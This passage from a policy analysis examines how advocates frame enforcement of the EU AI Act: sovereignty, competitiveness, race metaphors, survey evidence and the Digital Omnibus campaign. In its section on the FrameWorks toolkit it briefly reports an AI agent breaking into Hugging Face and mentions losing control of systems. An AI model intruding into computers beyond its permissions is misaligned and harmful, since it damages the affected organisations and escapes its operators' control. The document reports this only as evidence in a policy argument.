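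Velliet also recommends holding firm, because any retreat would damage the EU's credibility and encourage further demands. The strongest objection is that American retaliation may hurt people in other industries. When France's parliament considered a higher digital services tax, wine and spirits producers campaigned against it because they feared American tariffs. A steelworker may reasonably ask why steel exports should suffer for a rule about AI models. Advocates need an answer beyond "sovereignty". They could explain what the rule prevents, or ask the EU to support industries that face retaliation.

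Velliet quotes American officials who call EU regulation an attack on *American* sovereignty. The best reply is that the AI Act covers models sold in Europe, whatever the developer's nationality. That reply only works if the AI Office treats European developers the same way as foreign ones.

Some officials may now be more receptive to the sovereignty argument. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, writes that Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 was a turning point for many of them. But Scott also finds that the EU and US are gradually moving closer on the substance of AI governance. Presenting every rule as a stand against America could hinder that progress.

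### Other demands made in the name of sovereignty

Industry groups also invoke sovereignty to ask for lighter rules. *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU*, by the French employers' organisation MEDEF and the German industry federation BDI, calls AI a "sovereignty factor" and asks for a "simply regulated" European AI ecosystem. The reasoning is that Europe depends on foreign technology because it has too little computing power, data and skilled staff, and that heavy regulation makes it harder to catch up. Sovereignty here means European ownership of the technology. If the aim is to have more European AI companies, a rule that slows them down looks like a threat to sovereignty, even if the EU wrote it.

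BDI and MEDEF ask for "uniform and effective implementation" of the AI Act rather than its repeal, and they count trustworthy and secure AI among Europe's advantages. An advocate could cite both points to a business audience when asking for a capable AI Office.

The Commission's technological sovereignty package of 3 June 2026 is also mainly about ownership and supply. It includes a second Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to CFG, the latter aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, make data centres more sustainable, and let the most critical AI applications run on secure cloud services based in the EU. None of this gives the AI Office more people to test models, so a minister can support the whole package and still leave the AI Act unenforced.

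The package has started a separate debate about whether Europe should exclude foreign suppliers. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, opposes excluding suppliers by nationality. It says the EU should answer the problem by "building, not prohibiting", with faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets. Vendors have an interest in how officials define "sovereign". Amazon, for example, sells an "AWS European Sovereign Cloud", which keeps data and operations in the EU but still belongs to an American company. Whether that counts as sovereign depends on whether the buyer cares about location, ownership or the ability to switch providers.

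### Would more data centres make Europe independent?

The fiercest recent dispute about sovereignty concerns *Europe 2031*, a scenario that a group of AI researchers, investors and think tank staff published in June 2026, days before the order to Anthropic. In the story, Europe falls behind in AI and loses control of its future. In 2027, Germany and France propose using only European AI in critical public services. The organisations that have already switched to European AI suffer most in a wave of ransomware attacks because their defences are out of date. In 2029, the United States rations access to AI by country and halves most European countries' share of American cloud computing.

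The scenario puts Europe's current share of the world's AI computing power at 5% and the United States' at 80%. It argues that Europe needs leverage more than self-sufficiency. It recommends a huge expansion of energy, chips and data centres, partly in partnership with American companies, on terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee Europe access to the best models. It also recommends a coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada and Japan, so that together they could bargain for access or demand safer models.

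Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, objects that this would deepen the dependence on American companies that it is meant to address. Hosting 15% of the world's AI computing in 2031, the scenario's target, would take about 55 gigawatts of capacity, compared with about 2 today. Running that capacity all year would use roughly 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany used in 2024. Much of the capacity would run American models on American companies' clouds, and those companies would expect tax breaks, guaranteed electricity and looser environmental rules in return.

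Kaltheuner's most damaging objection draws on the scenario itself, in which the US government can halve Europe's computing allocation by executive decision in 2029. If it can do that, it is unclear why it would honour a guarantee of access. European jurisdiction would help somewhat, since courts could stop an owner from dismantling a data centre, but a developer could still refuse to supply its next model. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, also treats it as an open question whether a build-out would give Europe leverage.

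The scenario's point about the harm of waiting is fair. Kaltheuner notes that other models have recently matched the leading ones after an average of three to four months, so Europe might manage with slightly older models. That is probably true for office work, but in cybersecurity, an attacker with a few months' lead could do a lot of damage.

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that its enforcement does not depend on who wins this dispute. The AI Office can test an American model sold in the EU whether it runs in Virginia or in Frankfurt. If Europe becomes more dependent on such models, independent checks will matter more, but they may also become harder to carry out, because officials who need a company's data centres will hesitate to fine it. An advocate who supports a partnership with American providers should therefore ask for a clause saying that the partnership does not limit enforcement.

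### How the argument becomes a case for racing

The sovereignty argument can also be used to justify loosening safety rules for European developers, which most AI safety advocates do not want. If relying on American models is dangerous, Europe needs its own models soon, and testing takes time. Mistral, the French company most often named as Europe's hope in AI, has already asked for a delay to the rules.

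CFG promotes the code of practice and also proposes a "CERN for AI", a publicly governed institution that would train sovereign models and do safety research. Oversight and development can be compatible here, since a public laboratory could publish its safety work and accept outside inspection more readily than a company. But one of CFG's scenarios describes an arms race in which competition pushes safety aside. A European programme under pressure to match American models could also neglect safety.

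A less risky proposal appeared in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Europe would keep the people, computing power and data to build a good enough model quickly if it lost access to foreign ones, but it would not need a leading model of its own. This is closer to sovereignty as the freedom to switch. It would cost less than racing to build a leading model, though a team that never trains large models would soon lose the skill.

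The simplest protection against the racing argument is to say in the message that European developers must meet the same safety duties. Advocates should also give the actual reason for enforcement, which is that powerful models can cause serious harm and Europeans have decided how companies must deal with it, rather than citing dependence.

### One request for two audiences

Suppose an organisation wants the AI Office to have enough staff and to use its powers over general-purpose models. To a national ministry, it could write:

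"In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team. We ask you to support more technical posts in the EU budget and to lend the Office national experts until it can fill those posts. We also ask you to back the Commission when it demands documents from a developer or tests a model, whether the developer is American, Chinese or European. If governments want to change these rules, they should do so in the Council and Parliament, not in tariff talks."

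The text gives staff numbers because a ministry can do something about them. It lists nationalities to answer the charge of discrimination and to rule out an exemption for a European champion. The last sentence makes the sovereignty argument without using the word "sovereignty", which an official might take as a request to buy European cloud services. It also accepts that governments may change the law, so a ministry that supported the delay can still agree with it. It suits this audience well because the American letter of April 2025 went to national governments as well as the Commission.

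For the public, the same request could read:

Companies that sell the most powerful AI in Europe must check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Office can test it too, but it needs enough experts to do that, and it should not back down because a foreign government complains. The same rules must apply to European companies.

This version starts with the danger because few people know what a general-purpose model is or have a view on the Office's budget. "Should not back down" is a specific demand, in plainer words than "regulatory sovereignty". "A foreign government" fits the evidence and would still make sense after a change of president. Naming Trump might attract more attention, but it would encourage people to judge the rule by their opinion of him.

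Anyone who adds a poll to either text should check what the pollster asked. People who support fining social media companies want platform laws enforced, and people who want to replace American software have a view on ownership or switching providers. A ministry can't infer from either result whether voters want the AI Office to test models. A pollster could find out more directly by describing those tests, mentioning the possible cost in tariffs, and asking whether the EU should go ahead.

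## Whether these arguments concede the case for deregulation

Some people who want the AI Act enforced think its defenders should stop talking about competitiveness. They see it as the language of people who want to weaken the law, and think using it helps those people. A few have the same worry about sovereignty. These critics raise several different objections, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

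### Accepting an economic test

The Good Lobby's *Deregulation Dictionary*, a 2026 guide for campaigners to the language of officials and business groups, translates "competitiveness" as "profit at any cost". The Good Lobby argues that deregulation will remain a threat as long as people consider regulation guilty "until proven innocent".

Someone who defends a rule because it helps growth accepts growth as the test. Opponents can then apply the same test to rules with no economic benefit, such as the ban on social scoring. Compliance costs are also easier to count than prevented harm, because an official can add up the hours a company spends on documentation but has no record of the people a biased hiring system would have rejected.

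*The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, describes how companies first call safeguards burdens, then ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for delays and exemptions. epicenter.works' *Joint Letter to EU Institutions on Deregulation Agenda* similarly accuses large technology companies of watering down laws in the name of competitiveness. In autumn 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, called sovereignty and competitiveness "poorly defined and narrow motivations" for Europe's AI strategy. It cited the economist Paul Krugman, who had called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" and meaningless when applied to whole economies.

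Krugman's criticism is a problem for the claim that the AI Act makes Europe competitive. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a small software firm could assess its product once instead of 27 times, because that can be true whether or not economies compete.

The critics use the word "competitiveness" too. In the same dictionary entry, The Good Lobby writes that Europe's long-term competitiveness "depends on strong standards". It seems to object more to letting business groups define competitiveness than to the idea itself. Officials have to write about competitiveness whatever campaigners do, so if campaigners refused to discuss it, they would leave the definition to those groups.

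Gater and Hofmann also fear that repeating the word weakens other values. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for AI rules.

### When a profitable rule turns out to be expensive

The Good Lobby quotes Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, on the point that rules are often meant to damage a business model. Economic arguments tend to obscure this. A rule may reduce banks' profits so that taxpayers don't have to rescue them. Likewise, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work prevents developers from selling it to employers, as legislators intended.

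Advocates who promise that regulation will raise profits lose their argument if profits lag. European profit margins lagged after the GDPR, which defeats the case that it would help business, but someone who supports the law because it protects privacy can accept this and argue that privacy is worth the lower margins. The first real costs of the AI Act's high-risk duties will appear around December 2027, so people will soon be able to check today's promises.

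Any advantage European AI companies gain from compliance may not last. The AI Now Institute notes that these companies advertise compliance and trust to protect their market share, but that the largest American cloud companies are moving into the same market.

The usual answer is to present the economic benefit as an additional reason, so that the main reason still holds if the benefit never arrives. This is sensible, but opponents will attack the weakest reason, and a journalist may report only that exchange.

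A better answer is to argue about costs without promising a profit. The Commission had proposed to drop a registration duty for companies that work in a high-risk area but decide that their own system is not high-risk. In February 2026, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter from dozens of organisations and academics, cited the Commission's own estimate that registration would take a company at most two and a half hours on average and cost about €100. The signatories wrote that saving this amount would not improve competitiveness, while dropping the duty would let companies exempt themselves from the high-risk rules unnoticed.

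The argument for registration does not depend on registration making money, and it would still hold if the true cost were €300. But it suits cheap duties, whereas a quality management system that costs hundreds of thousands of euros needs a defence based on what it prevents.

### Risks that customers do not pay to avoid

The argument from commercial trust works when the buyer is the one who gets hurt. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic system may change supplier. But if someone uses a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, and its customers may still be happy with the product.

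Preventing such an attack could mean delaying a model or never releasing it. Suppose six months of testing would cost a developer €500 million in sales but prevent an attack that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening and would do €100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is €1 billion, so society gains from the delay. The developer loses money, unless a law or a court would make it pay for the damage.

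Investors may not mind a dangerous model either. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public interest groups working on AI, observes in *Shaping the AI debate* that Anthropic's valuation soared while the company warned that its Mythos model could upend countries' economies and security. Investors may have been attracted by the model's abilities or the company's sales, but the warnings evidently did not deter them.

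One reply is that a serious accident would drive customers away from the whole industry and probably lead to harsher laws. This is a reason to regulate every developer, since any one of them may take the risk, assuming that no accident will happen or that another developer will cause it. This argument will not persuade an official who doubts the danger.

This objection is largely right. Commercial trust cannot be the main argument for regulating severe risks, and presenting it that way would fail Whittlestone's condition that a policy must genuinely serve the goal it is attached to. Sovereignty cannot be the main argument either, because it gives Europeans no reason to refuse a dangerous model. An advocate has to give them that reason by describing the danger.

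### Race language and national champions

The case against talking about a race comes from research that Daniel Stone presented at Cambridge in August 2024, a month before the Draghi report. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) sorted the metaphors in 300,000 words of text from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from committee hearings. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a race. Advocates often described a war, but they disagreed about the enemy and rarely said what victory would look like.

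Stone thinks this drives the public towards industry. People accept that the stakes are high and look for an enemy bad enough to justify a war. Most distrust technology bosses but don't think they are that evil, so they settle on a foreign state, perhaps China. Supporting a national champion then sounds reasonable. Once people see AI development as a race, they use rules only to stop the winner from cheating and don't ask whether the race should take place.

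A sample of texts cannot establish that chain of events. Stone used social media comments to represent the public and did not follow anyone from hearing a war metaphor to backing a champion. The talk also describes an American experiment in which 500 people read the same crime statistics. Readers who saw crime described as a beast tended to want more police and prisons, while those who saw it described as a virus tended to prefer social reform. This suggests metaphors can affect people's policy preferences, but the experiment was not about AI or races.

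Advocates can argue for a single European rulebook without mentioning a race, and Gater and Hofmann's interviewees disliked race imagery. The sovereignty argument is more likely to suggest a race because it already involves a foreign government. If Stone is right, some listeners will take it as a reason to support Mistral, the French AI company.

Stone advises campaigners to say who is responsible and what success would look like. "Europe must win the race for trustworthy AI" does neither. An advocate could instead write: "By 2028, the AI Office should have tested the most powerful models sold in Europe, and their developers should have fixed the dangers it found."

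### Whether the public needs an economic reason

Advocates would have to live with these problems if voters cared mainly about growth, but the best evidence suggests that many voters put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair.

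The proposals varied at random in three respects: whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, whether the rules would be national or international, and whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Germany's gap was among the largest of the countries surveyed, while China's was too small to rule out chance. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in this preference. About 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

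Elites favoured safety less strongly than other people did. Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, which describes many EU policymakers. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, officials may want reasons besides safety more than the public does. The same elites were also more in favour than other people of having governments, not technology firms, write the rules, which should help anyone asking for a stronger AI Office.

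Germany was the only EU country in the survey, so the results may not hold for Poland or Spain. Lundgren and Tallberg tested policies, not messages. Respondents did not read safety and economic arguments for the same rule, so the experiment cannot show which persuades more people. It also made respondents choose between safety and innovation, while advocates who argue from competitiveness say that Europe can have both. The proposals did not mention higher prices or American tariffs, and none concerned biological weapons or loss of control. Even so, the results give advocates little reason to conceal their safety concerns behind economic arguments when they speak to the public.

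### Starting from rights and harms

The most developed alternative in Brussels is EDRi's *Make It Real* (2026), a programme that 13 organisations launched on 23 June as an answer to the Antwerp declaration, a 2024 appeal by industry for a "European Industrial Deal". *Make It Real* starts from trust and autonomy, and calls for stable funding for regulators, redress for people harmed by automated systems, and public purchasing that favours technology that respects people's rights. The organisations also try to reclaim the word "simplification", arguing that it should help people use their rights, companies understand their legal obligations, and regulators enforce the law.

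EDRi and its partners still make an economic argument, calling a Europe where people can act on their rights the strongest foundation for a "competitive, resilient and just digital economy". EDRi's *Announcing the Summit "Fight for Us, not for Them"* promised that the launch event would present evidence of a "business case" for EU digital rules. Unlike the usual competitiveness message, this argument puts rights first and treats the economic benefit as following from them. AI safety groups could use the same order but would need their own demands, since none of the programme's demands concerns testing models for severe risks.

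The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), an American toolkit, recommends leading with justice and showing the human decisions behind AI. Its sample message is that AI finds patterns in data, that the data reflect existing inequalities, and that people can choose to design and govern AI differently. This approach suits a campaign about hiring software or welfare decisions.

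The FrameWorks Institute's advice on describing AI suits some severe risks less well. It advises against describing AI as if it had intentions, and defines it as a process that finds patterns to make predictions or support decisions. That definition would leave many readers puzzled about how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Advocates can still follow the advice about human decisions by saying who built the agent, who gave it access to other computers and who failed to stop it. They should still mention the possibility of losing control of a system, even though it is awkward to explain. The toolkit gives no test results, so it doesn't show whether such a warning makes people fatalistic or more willing to regulate.

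The European AI & Society Fund worked with the foundation Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab to interview and survey civil society organisations about their communications. Campaigners themselves saw the lack of "an articulated alternative vision for AI" as the greatest barrier, and said that focusing on harms had created fatalism and apathy. The fund gives grants for this kind of work and so has an interest in finding a need for it, but Stone had made much the same complaint two years earlier.

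### What the fight over the Omnibus can show

The campaign against the AI part of the Digital Omnibus looks like a natural test, because groups used different arguments and got different results. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) came before the proposal. In November 2025, 127 organisations demanded an immediate halt to any reopening of EU digital laws (Dachwitz, 2025). A later letter from HOPE (2026), which represents European hospitals, addressed AI in regulated products.

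| Demand | Main arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delay or reopen the AI Act (EDRi, July 2025) | Rights, better law-making, legal certainty | Lost |
| Do not reopen EU digital laws (Dachwitz, November 2025) | Human rights and democracy | Lost for the AI Act |
| Keep the registration duty (Access Now, February 2026) | Rights, the single market, fairness to responsible companies, the €100 saving | Won, with less public information |
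| Keep regulated products under the AI Act (HOPE, April 2026) | Consumer protection, product safety, trust, responsible innovation | Mostly won; machinery moved out |

The letter of July 2025 used a business argument, legal certainty, and still failed, so the outcomes do not establish that economic arguments win and appeals to rights lose. The demands also differed in difficulty, because stopping the whole Omnibus required defeating the Commission and a large majority in Parliament, while keeping the register meant defending a duty that cost €100.

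Laura Caroli, an AI policy specialist who signed the letter about the register, gives other explanations for the outcome. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), she attributes much of the delay to the August deadline and the missing technical standards. Parliament wanted to take all twelve regulated product sectors out of the Act. Most governments had little enthusiasm for this, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for it personally, and France and Italy came to support Germany's position. The compromise was to take out only machinery. Merz lobbied for the change even though Germans had shown one of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

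The register also had powerful supporters. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that deleting the duty to register would tempt companies to claim exemptions they did not deserve (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In the same opinion, they asked legislators to keep requiring companies to ensure AI literacy among their staff and to keep delays short. Legislators kept the register but softened the literacy duty and delayed the high-risk rules. Since the same institutions made these requests in the same tone and succeeded only on the register, something besides the message must have mattered.

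Accounts differ on how much the campaign won. The law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Digital Regulation*, describes the registration duty as retained "in full". In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL, which took part in the campaign, credits civil society with saving the duty but regrets that companies no longer have to publish where a system is in use or why they consider it exempt. This change undermines one of the letter's economic arguments. The signatories had warned that, without a register, nobody would notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. The public entries will no longer reliably show such a difference.

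The clearest victory for an argument from harm was the ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The Commission had not proposed it. Caroli attributes the ban to the millions of sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A Parliament preoccupied with competitiveness can therefore still tighten the law when the harm is obvious and recent. But advocates cannot create such a scandal when they need one. EDRi also objected that legislators had rushed the ban through the wrong procedure.

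Legislators barely touched the rules on general-purpose models, so AI safety groups can learn little from the campaign about how to defend those rules if governments try to weaken them.

To find out which message works, someone would have to make the same request with different arguments. Before the next dispute, a coalition could send half of the relevant MEPs' offices a briefing on an amendment that starts with harm, and the other half a briefing on the same amendment that starts with economic costs. It would learn little from the votes, because MEPs mostly follow their political groups, and some offices would discuss the briefings with each other. But it could count how many offices in each half agreed to a meeting, and ask negotiators afterwards which argument they had repeated to colleagues.
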